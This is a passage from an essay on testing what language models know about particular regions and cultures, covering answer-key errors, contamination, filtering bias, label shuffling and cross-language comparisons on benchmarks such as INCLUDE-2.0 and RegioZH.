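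Land and Bikel found errors in answer keys by looking for items on which better models do worse. For each item, they fitted one curve in which a very strong model always matches the key and another in which it never does. If the second fits better, the key is probably wrong. They tested this method on answers from 114 models to seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys. According to one wrong key, women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

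That 95% depends on GPT-5.4's judgment of which keys were wrong, made after comparing the responses of several strong models. For locally held knowledge, those models may all make the same mistake. If they all place the Axuri Beltza in Biscay, the method could flag the correct key, Navarre, as an error. Researchers should therefore use the method to choose which items residents check, not to delete items automatically.

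A simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten best models disagreed with the answer key, worked almost as well. Of the 200 items ranked highest, 91.5% had wrong keys.

In either case, researchers should also have residents check a random sample of questions and answers from each region. If correcting the answer keys shrinks the gap to within its margin of error, the gap came from errors in the keys.

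### Different writers and sources

When each region has its own question writers, as in the Indonesian test, a gap between regions may come from differences between the writers. It may also come from the sources used, because a tourist office's website leads to questions about castles and cheese, while a statistical yearbook leads to questions about employment rates.

In a better design, each writer produces questions about several regions, and each region's questions draw on the same mix of tourist guides, local newspapers, museum pages and official reports. Outsiders can draft questions from sources about a region, but residents should check them. Researchers can then estimate how much of the gap depends on the writer and how much on the region.

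The best check on an existing benchmark is a second set of items by new writers, who use different sources but cover the same topics in the same proportions. Suppose region B is 16 points behind on the first set. If it is 14 points behind on the second, the gap probably doesn't depend on one team's choices. If it is level on the second, the first result is probably an artefact, provided that both sets are large enough. Both teams could still find better material on famous regions, so the comparison with residents is also necessary when the gap appears in both sets.

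Rewording the old questions is a weaker check because it keeps the same facts, but it can be useful when it changes what the test taker has to recall. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of everyday culture in words and pictures, asks some questions in reverse, giving a thing and asking which place it belongs to. This widened the gap between well-documented and poorly documented places (mostly countries). A model may correctly answer what people eat in a little-known place but name a better-known place when given the dish.

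Having a model write the new items can also create problems. Balepur and colleagues found that some of the supposedly wrong options that models added to make MMLU-Pro harder were implausible, and others were correct.

### Questions that were already online

A model's training text may include a test item and its answer, which raises the model's score without showing that it knows much else about the subject. If quiz sites cover Brittany but not Centre-Val de Loire, a model trained on them will seem to know Brittany better than it does.

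Balepur and colleagues check for exposure by searching the web for the question and its answer. A model then judges whether the results contain the test item itself or only the fact it asks about. They found 47% of TruthfulQA, a well-known test of common misconceptions, online. The models they tested tended to score higher on exposed items. People agreed with 86% of the check's flags, but it missed many items that people could find, so a clean result is only weak evidence that an item is not online.

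Mosolova and Seddah searched FineWeb2, a very large web collection, for mentions of the quiz site that supplied TriviaRoomQA's questions and found only 214. This is reassuring, but other sites might have copied the questions without mentioning the quiz site.

The safest check is to write new items and keep them off the web. In *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge*, a German study of general knowledge, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) compared published items with new, unpublished ones. They gave 12 published and 24 unpublished items to 316 adults and to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model they had trained on 129 other questions in the same format.

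| Test taker | 12 published items | 24 unpublished items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81% | 60% |
| Participants | 63% | 65% |

The model beat people by 18 points on the published items and lost by 5 on the new ones. People found the two sets about equally hard, so the new items weren't harder in general. Wigbels and colleagues suggest that the model had probably seen the published items in training.

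This is plausible, but the sets are very small. If we treat the items as samples from larger pools, the model's drop of 21 points has a margin of error of about 30 points. The published items may also have been about subjects that are better covered in text, even if nobody had copied the items.

Some larger models did better than the participants on the unpublished items, so the result doesn't show that people do better than models on new questions in general. In an appendix, Wigbels and colleagues tested larger models on all 36 items, and Mistral-7B scored 88%. Even if it got all 12 published items right, it would have got about 81% of the unpublished ones right, compared with the participants' 65%. By the same calculation, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got at least 74% of them right. Both models are still small by 2026 standards.

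For a regional test, researchers could use both published items and new, unpublished ones for every region. If region A leads by 15 points on the published items and 2 on the new ones, and residents find the two sets equally hard, the model's earlier exposure to the published items is a likely cause of the larger lead. Searching for each published item would help confirm this.

### Filtering by what models get wrong

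Researchers often look for flawed questions among those that most models miss. This finds many real errors, but it can also make a gap look smaller. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right for region A and 60 of 100 for region B, and reviewers delete half of the questions it missed in each. The model then scores 80 out of 90, or 89%, on A and 60 out of 80, or 75%, on B. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14, even if nothing was wrong with the deleted questions.

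To make a benchmark harder, researchers also commonly use the opposite filter, keeping only the items that a reference model got wrong. That model would then score zero on both regions and show no gap. The filter would also distort the gap for other models that make similar mistakes.

Reviewers of the French benchmark removed 41 questions in this way. These were only 1.3% of the total, but they could matter if many of them came from one small region. Mosolova and Seddah kept 362 questions that all 30 models got wrong, such as one on the colour of the label on a Belgian beer. Some of these may have wrong answer keys, while others are obscure.

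To avoid this problem, researchers should review the same share of items from every region, including items that models answered correctly, and delete only those with a stated fault. They should also report the gap before and after deletion. If the gap appears only after items were removed because of models' answers, the removal probably created it.

### Swapping and shuffling region names

A question may name a region without testing knowledge of it. In the Indonesian test, GPT-4 lost less than 7 points when the questions no longer gave a location. Researchers can check whether a model uses the region's name by changing the name and seeing whether the model's answer changes when it should.

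The Indian gift question works well for this, because a model that answers "bangles" for both the South and the North has probably not used the region's name. When all regions agree on a question, the answer should stay the same, and a model that changes it may be relying on a stereotype. Researchers need residents' answers for both regions, or they can't tell a correct change from a wrong one.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) uses questions of this kind for whole countries, such as which city the user most likely lives in. Researchers can also remove the place name, and *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model do this. In a small test with 14 cultural cases and five models, *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic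 Reasoning* (2026) found that naming the country barely changed the automatic scores for meaning. If scores for one region stay high without its name and scores for another fall sharply, the first region's questions probably contain other clues or ask about customs found everywhere.

Shuffling the labels answers a different question, which is how large a gap chance alone would produce. It works in four steps:

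1. Keep the model's marks for every item as they are.
2. Reassign the region labels at random, so that each region keeps the same number of items.
3. Calculate the gap between the best and worst regions, and repeat this several thousand times.
4. Count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

If this happens in 30% of the shuffles, chance is a good explanation, but at 0.1% it is a poor one. Researchers should keep items from the same document together when shuffling, since moving them separately would make chance gaps look too small. They can also shuffle only within topics, so that a difference in topic mix like the one in France doesn't count as a regional gap.

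However, a gap can pass this test whether it is real or an artefact of the questions. If every item about region B is harder, the gap will be far larger than in the shuffles.

### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, since they can make the expensive ones unnecessary. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Before writing any items, fix the topics, the types of source and the number of items for each region, and assign each writer to several regions. Write some of the items for every region offline and keep them unpublished.
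2. Have residents check the same share of keys in every region before any model takes the test. Correct or remove faulty items and record the reason.
3. Show models the options without the questions. If they do clearly better for some regions, rewrite the wrong options there or switch to free answers.
4. Run the full test and count missing and unreadable answers by region. If they differ, fix the format first.
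5. Calculate the gap with its margin of error and shuffle the labels by document and within topics. If chance could easily produce the gap, collect more items before trying to explain it.
6. Search for the published items online and compare them with the unpublished ones. If the gap exists only on items that were online, report it as an effect of exposure.
7. Swap and remove the region names. Set aside the items whose answer is the same everywhere, then recalculate the gap on the rest.
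8. Give the items to similar groups of residents in each region and calculate the adjusted gap. If it is close to zero, the items were probably harder for one region.
9. If a gap remains, have a second team write new items from other sources, and repeat the test with the new items and the same models.

A gap that remains after the ninth step is probably real. Researchers who can't afford to test residents should report that one region's questions may be harder, even if they have tested many models.

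## Whether the model lacks the fact or fails to produce it

In Singapore and Malaysia, someone who orders a cup of *ti qiu*, Chinese for "kick the ball", may want Milo, a chocolate malt drink. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the phrase in a test of regional Chinese, and one of the replies wrongly describes the speaker as kicking a ball around a coffee shop.

A model could accept that reply because its training text never contained the usage. It could also have trouble understanding the sentence, since people in Singapore mix Chinese with English and Malay. Or it could have learned the usage but read the phrase in its ordinary sense because nothing in the prompt emphasized Singapore. The score is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ: respectively, more text about the region, more training in its language, and a better prompt.

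### The same questions in two languages

Asking a model each question in two languages helps show whether it lacks the fact or has a weak command of one language. Romanou and colleagues did this with INCLUDE-2.0, which has over 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. Most come from school and university exams, professional tests, and licensing tests such as those for driving. GPT-5.5 translated all the questions into English and sorted them into the four kinds of item introduced earlier. In this dataset, a "region" is usually a whole country.

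The table gives the average accuracy of four commercial models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every language has equal weight, so the 273 questions in Tangale, a Nigerian language, count as much as the 12,425 in Chinese.

| Kind of item | Original language | English | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | 77.2% | 75.2% | +2.0 |
| Answer depends on the region | 73.7% | 68.4% | +5.3 |
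| Widely documented regional fact | 83.8% | 81.7% | +2.1 |
| Locally held knowledge | 69.3% | 60.8% | +8.5 |

In the original languages, these commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on locally held knowledge than on widely documented facts, and 19 open models scored an average of 14.4 points lower. In English, the commercial models scored 20.9 points lower.

Even the locally held items come from exams, so someone had written the facts down and taught them. Models would probably do worse on customs that have never appeared on an exam. The exams also differ in subject and difficulty, and Romanou and colleagues warn against using the scores to compare what models know about different countries.

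The commercial models did slightly better in the original languages even on questions whose answer is the same everywhere. An arithmetic question should be no harder in English, so translation probably made some questions worse. The effect may be greater for questions about local knowledge, which includes specialised local terms. Translating a question into English may also remove what it tests, such as how to spell a word in Twi, a Ghanaian language. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in the benchmark, with 28,000 questions.

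### Right in both languages, one or neither

Each question can have four outcomes: the model is right in both languages, only in the original, only in English, or in neither. We can work out the shares from the published figures for all items that concern a region:

| Model | Both | Original only | English only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.3% | 13.6% | 3.8% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 18.8% |
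| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.3% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.6% | 12.3% | 8.0% | 24.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.2% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.9% | 13.0% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

If a model answers correctly only in English, it may contain the fact but process the question poorly in the original language. If it answers correctly only in the original language, the local wording may have helped it retrieve the fact, or the English translation may be bad.

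Some of these results are also due to luck. A model that guesses independently in each language will get both versions right 1 time in 16, only the original right 3 times, only the English right 3 times, and neither right 9 times. Guessing is equally likely to succeed in either language, so the difference between the two middle columns is more informative than either column alone. GPT-5.5 got only the original right 7.2 points more often than it got only the English right. For Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model, the difference was 11 points in favour of English.

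Llama seems to do better in English mostly because it is generally weaker in the other languages. Of the regional questions it answered correctly in English, it missed 57.5% in the original language. The figure was 54.2% for questions whose answer is the same everywhere. Across all the models, the regional figure was at most 5.8 points higher than the general one.

A wrong answer in both languages suggests that the model lacks the fact, but doesn't prove it. Each model was given only one wording of each question per language, and the OpenAI models ran at a low reasoning setting. A hint, another wording or more time to reason might have produced some of the correct answers.

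Romanou and colleagues therefore also looked for "knowledge-dark" items, on which 23 models together do no better than chance in either language. These made up 13.6% of the widely documented and locally held items. The shares were much higher for Ghana (34.2% of 5,708 items), Nigeria (30.0% of 8,406) and Ethiopia (25.3% of 2,013).

This is better evidence of missing knowledge than one model's mistakes, but most of the 23 models are open and several are small. An item could count as dark even if all four commercial models answered it correctly, because five correct answers out of 23 is still below the chance level of 25%.

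The models also did significantly worse than chance on about half of the dark items for Ghana and Nigeria. For Qatar, 37.5% of all items were dark, and the models did significantly worse than chance on most of these (32.8% of all items), though the sample had only 259 questions. Models guessing at random should be right about a quarter of the time. If they do worse, something is drawing them to the same wrong option. The cause could be a better-known fact from another country or an error in the answer key.

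The results for Galician, the language of Galicia in north-west Spain, show why the answer key needs checking. The best score on the 350 Galician questions was Gemini 3.5 Flash's 31.7%, not far above chance. Galician is close to both Portuguese and Spanish, so a leading model is unlikely to have much trouble reading it. Residents should check a sample of the questions before anyone concludes that models know almost nothing about Galicia.

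### When a model sorts the questions

The 14.5-point drop depends on GPT-5.5's decisions about which facts are widely documented and which are locally held. To check its labels, two people sorted 100 questions, 25 from each of GPT-5.5's categories, using the English translations. They agreed with each other on 76. With four categories, about 26% agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

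kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.68

The paper's main text gives a kappa of 0.676 as the agreement between people and GPT-5.5. According to the appendix, 0.676 is the agreement between the two people, and GPT-5.5's average kappa with them was 0.727. Either figure is respectable, but even the two people disagreed on about a quarter of the questions.

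Random mistakes in the labels would make the drop look too small. If one in five items in each group belonged in the other, the measured drop would be 60% of the true one, so a measured drop of 14.5 points would correspond to a true drop of about 24.

A systematic labelling mistake by GPT-5.5 could make the drop look too large. GPT-5.5 labelled a question "locally held" if answering it would usually require local sources, and it may have been more likely to apply the label when the subject was unfamiliar to it. The label would then partly mean "hard for GPT-5.5", and models trained on similar text would score lower on those items. People who don't know the country could make the same mistake, so their agreement with GPT-5.5 doesn't rule it out. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the label needs an independent measure of how available each fact is. One such measure is the number of documents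 that contain the answer, which researchers have already counted for trivia.

### A local advantage hidden by weak language

In the first table of INCLUDE-2.0 scores, commercial models scored 8.5 points higher in the original language than in English on questions about locally held knowledge, but only 2.0 points higher on questions with the same answer everywhere. The larger gain on local questions suggests that the local language helps models recall local facts.

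Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, built a measure on this idea and applied it to 79 models and 13 languages, each tied to a country or a wider area. They asked general and cultural questions in both English and the local language. Suppose that weak command of the local language lowers a model's log odds of a correct answer by p on every kind of question, while asking in that language makes local knowledge easier to recall and raises the log odds by a on cultural questions. Then

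local minus English, general items = −p

local minus English, cultural items = −p + a

Subtracting the first line from the second removes p and leaves a, the local knowledge advantage:

a = (local − English on cultural items) − (local − English on general items)

Here is an example with invented scores, with the log odds in brackets:

| Items | English | Local language | Local minus English, in log odds |
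|---|---|---|---|
| General | 80% (1.39) | 65% (0.62) | −0.77 |
| Cultural | 60% (0.41) | 55% (0.20) | −0.21 |

The model does worse in the local language on both sets, so a user would get more right answers about the culture by asking in English. But the local knowledge advantage is still positive, at −0.21 + 0.77 = +0.56. If the model's weakness in the language had hurt it as much on cultural items as on general ones, its score on the cultural items would have fallen from 60% to about 41%, but it fell only to 55%.

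Zhang and colleagues found this pattern almost everywhere. On general questions, models did better in English than in every local language shown, by 0.79 on average, enough to lower a score from 70% in English to about 51% in the local language. On cultural questions, the local language was ahead by 0.48 for Chinese and 0.42 for French, while English was ahead for most others. After subtracting the gap on general questions, the local language had an advantage in 98% of the combinations of model and language, averaging about 0.75.

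The subtraction is valid only if a model's weakness in a language lowers the log odds of a correct answer by the same amount on both sets of questions. Zhang and colleagues also assume that a question is equally hard in every language it has been translated into. These assumptions could fail in at least three ways, all of which would make the local advantage look larger than it is.

Translation may inflate the measured advantage because the two sets of questions were translated in opposite directions. Translators put the general questions from English into the local languages, while Claude Sonnet 4 put the cultural questions from the local languages into English. If translation makes a question harder by t, it lowers local-language scores on general questions and English scores on cultural questions, which adds 2t to the measured advantage. The researchers kept only the English versions that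 native speakers gave the top quality rating, so t may be small. But even a good translation can lose a familiar phrase that would have helped the model.

Guessing also distorts the results, because the item response model behind the scores doesn't account for lucky answers. A hypothetical model might know 60% of the answers to general questions and 30% of the answers to cultural ones when asked in English. In the local language, it can't understand a third of the questions it would otherwise have answered, whatever their subject. With four options and blind guessing, its scores fall from 70% to 55% on general items and from 47.5% to 40% on cultural ones. The formula gives a local advantage of 0.34, although the change of language reduced both kinds of knowledge by the same proportion. The researchers excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set, but this model would pass.

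The questions may also have been online before the test. The general questions come from a version of MMLU, whose English original has been on the web for years. Many of the cultural questions come from local exams, which people may have posted in the local language. A model trained on these pages would have an unfair advantage in English on the general questions and in the local language on the cultural ones.

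These problems could explain a good part of the 0.75 average, but they are less able to explain why models differ on the same questions. In Chinese, models built in China had an average advantage of 1.44, compared with 0.74 for the others. In Arabic, models from the United Arab Emirates had an average advantage of 1.25, compared with 0.65 for the others. All the models were given the same translations, so the extra advantage probably comes from training, though the training data could have included some of the test questions.

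INCLUDE-2.0 offers another check, because all its translations go from the original language into English. If translation lowers scores on general and local questions equally, the subtraction cancels the effect. Applied to the commercial models' average scores, the formula gives an advantage of about 0.26 for locally held knowledge and almost none for widely documented facts. The local figure is roughly a third of Zhang and colleagues' average, although the models and questions were different. The local advantage is probably real for leading models, but smaller than 0.75.

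Training in a language can improve a model's scores without deepening its local knowledge. Zhang and colleagues looked at five models, each adapted to one language, and all five did better on cultural questions in that language than in English. The local knowledge advantage was larger for the Greek and Polish models than for general models, but slightly smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones. As with the Llama models trained on Basque text, it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from the language of the text and how much from its content.

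### One written language in five places

Comparing languages doesn't help with regions that share a language, such as Île-de-France and Centre-Val de Loire. RegioZH is closer to that situation, since it tests written Chinese from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. Singapore and Malaysia are whole countries, so the differences between these places may be larger than those between regions of one country.

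Three people from each place wrote questions about its slang, institutions and manners, and three linguists checked them, leaving 2,607 items. Most have four options, any number of which can be right, and a test taker must select all the right options and no others. Random guessing would succeed less than 7% of the time. The table gives the average for 11 models, the scores of the two best, and a human baseline.

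| Place | Average of 11 models | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 81.9% | 77.6% | 83.4% |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 85.6% |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 73.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 80.8% | 61.5% | 81.5% |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 42.7% | 57.7% | 79.5% |

The models' average was 29.4 points lower on Singapore than on Taiwan, while people's scores differed by only 3.9 points. If the people answered about the place they came from, harder questions about Singapore can explain only a small part of the models' gap.

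The scoring rule explains some of the difference between places, because questions with different numbers of right answers vary in how hard they are to get exactly right. When Zheng and colleagues gave every place the same mix of these questions, the average score rose to 39.7% for Singapore and fell to 35.2% for Hong Kong. Both were still well behind Taiwan, which had 58.8%, but Hong Kong replaced Singapore as the lowest.

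The low scores for Hong Kong and Singapore seem to have different causes. The Hong Kong questions are mostly in written Cantonese, which differs from standard Chinese in vocabulary and grammar. DeepSeek almost matched the human score on them, while SEA-LION, a model built for South-East Asia, scored 74.2% on Taiwan but only 8.5% on Hong Kong, close to blind guessing. SEA-LION's drop looks more like trouble with Cantonese, or with giving an answer in the required form, than ignorance of many separate customs. On Singapore, even the best model scored almost 22 points below people.

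Zheng and colleagues also asked models to explain the local words in each question. Three other models judged the explanations by majority vote, and their verdicts agreed with people's 87% of the time. When GLM-4-32B got a Singapore question wrong, it had misexplained or left out at least one local word in 60% of cases. When it got a mainland China question wrong, it had explained all the local words correctly in about half of cases.

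A model can interpret a word correctly and still fail to apply that meaning. One question uses *zuo gong*, which means "to work" in Singapore and Malaysia but usually "workmanship" in mainland China. GLM-4 correctly interpreted it as "work" in the speaker's sentence, but then accepted a reply about the price of handicrafts as sensible.

A model's confidence is a poor sign of whether it has made such a mistake. In a separate test, Qwen3-30B ranked every possible set of answers by probability. On the Singapore questions, it gave its first choice an average probability of 79%, but that choice was right only 6% of the time.

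### What a better prompt recovered

If a model has learned a fact but the prompt doesn't bring it out, a better prompt should help. Zheng and colleagues tried two such prompts on five of the models. The "persona" prompt told the model that it was an expert on the language and culture of the named place and asked it to explain its choice. The guided prompt left out the place and asked the model to work out where the question came from, list the local words with their meanings, and then answer.

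| Model | Plain prompt | Persona | Guided reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.6% | 73.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.9% | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.7% | 63.2% | 62.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 48.8% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% | 34.0% | 29.5% |

The persona prompt raised scores in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and place, and the guided prompt raised them in 14. Guided reasoning helped GPT-5.1 in all five places, but it can make answers worse when a model gets the place or a word wrong at the start and builds on the mistake.

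Most of the gains are small enough to depend on details of the prompt. With one rewording of the persona prompt, GPT-5.1 scored 69.0%, slightly below its result with the plain prompt. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama's gain from the persona prompt fell from 7.6 points to 3.8. The persona prompt also names the place, assigns a role and asks for an explanation, so we can't tell which of these helped.

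The gains were also small compared with the gap between the models and people. On Singapore, the five models averaged about 37% with the plain prompt, roughly 43 points below people, and the persona prompt added 3.8 points, about a tenth of the gap. On Hong Kong, the gap was about 28 points, and the persona prompt added 3.9, about a seventh of it. The models may lack the rest of the knowledge, or they may have it but not produce it with either prompt.

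Naming the region helps most when the question doesn't already make it clear. On *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), the 44-language predecessor of INCLUDE-2.0, GPT-4o scored 77.3% with instructions in the question's language and 76.2% when these also named the region and asked it to consider the local culture. A question in Greek from a Greek exam leaves little doubt about the country. Naming the province did help GPT-4 on the Indonesian benchmark, because the same sentence about a wedding could come from Aceh or Bali. Without the name, a model may answer for its default region.

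### Search and the feeling of familiarity

A prompt can only bring out what a model has already learned, but a search can supply what is missing. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) tested this at the national level for ten countries in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash access to Google search, and they gave it and two other small models passages from a collection of over 460,000 texts about culture, ranging from Wikipedia summaries to names of dishes.

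Search clearly improved Gemini's scores on multiple-choice questions about everyday life and social norms. On everyday life in Ethiopia, Gemini's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 74.2%. The text collection raised accuracy only to 62.9% at best, partly because it lacked many relevant facts.

One question was about the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, and the options were "coffee", LG Twins, Persepolis and Real Madrid. Without help, Gemini chose Real Madrid. With search, it chose "coffee", meaning the club Ethiopian Coffee. Some versions that used the text collection also got it right, although none of the passages they received mentioned the club. Selective retrieval found only a general text about sport in Ethiopia, which may have been enough to steer the model away from teams in South Korea, Iran and Spain. A correct answer here therefore doesn't show that the model had come across Ethiopian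 Coffee.

Search also made Gemini more likely to repeat stereotypes. In another test, the model was given a description of a person, such as "a fighter", and had to pick the person's nationality from four options or answer "unsure". Only "unsure" counted as correct, and Gemini chose it considerably less often with search than without. A search for an answer will find the many web pages that describe supposed national traits.

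The researchers then asked whether people from each country would notice an improvement. They turned ten of the multiple-choice questions into requests for stories, such as one about people eating fruit in China. Nine people from each of the ten countries rated how culturally informed the stories were, from 0 to 4, without knowing how the model had produced them. Neither search nor the text collection made a significant difference to the ratings. With 90 people giving 30 ratings each, the study was very likely to detect even a fairly modest effect, so the sample size is unlikely to explain the result.

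The task may be a better explanation for the ratings. With search, Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes summarised the subject instead of telling a story, and people gave those answers low marks. Stories written without search could already contain plenty of local detail. One about a family dinner in Mexico City had mole poblano, tequila and traditional songs, so a few more dishes from the web would have added little. Current models write and search better and might get different ratings.

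Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that knowing facts about a culture is different from cultural fluency, which they describe as writing and speaking like someone with first-hand experience of it. Multiple-choice tests measure knowledge of facts. The options show the model what kind of answer to give, and the question writer has already chosen which fact matters. When a couple asks what to take to friends with a new baby in Chennai, the model has to come up with bangles without that help, judge whether they suit this family, and leave out the other customs it could mention.

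Rating a made-up story doesn't measure this very well either. A closer test would be to give residents real questions from visitors, each with one answer from a model and one from a neighbour, and ask them which answer they would pass on to a friend.
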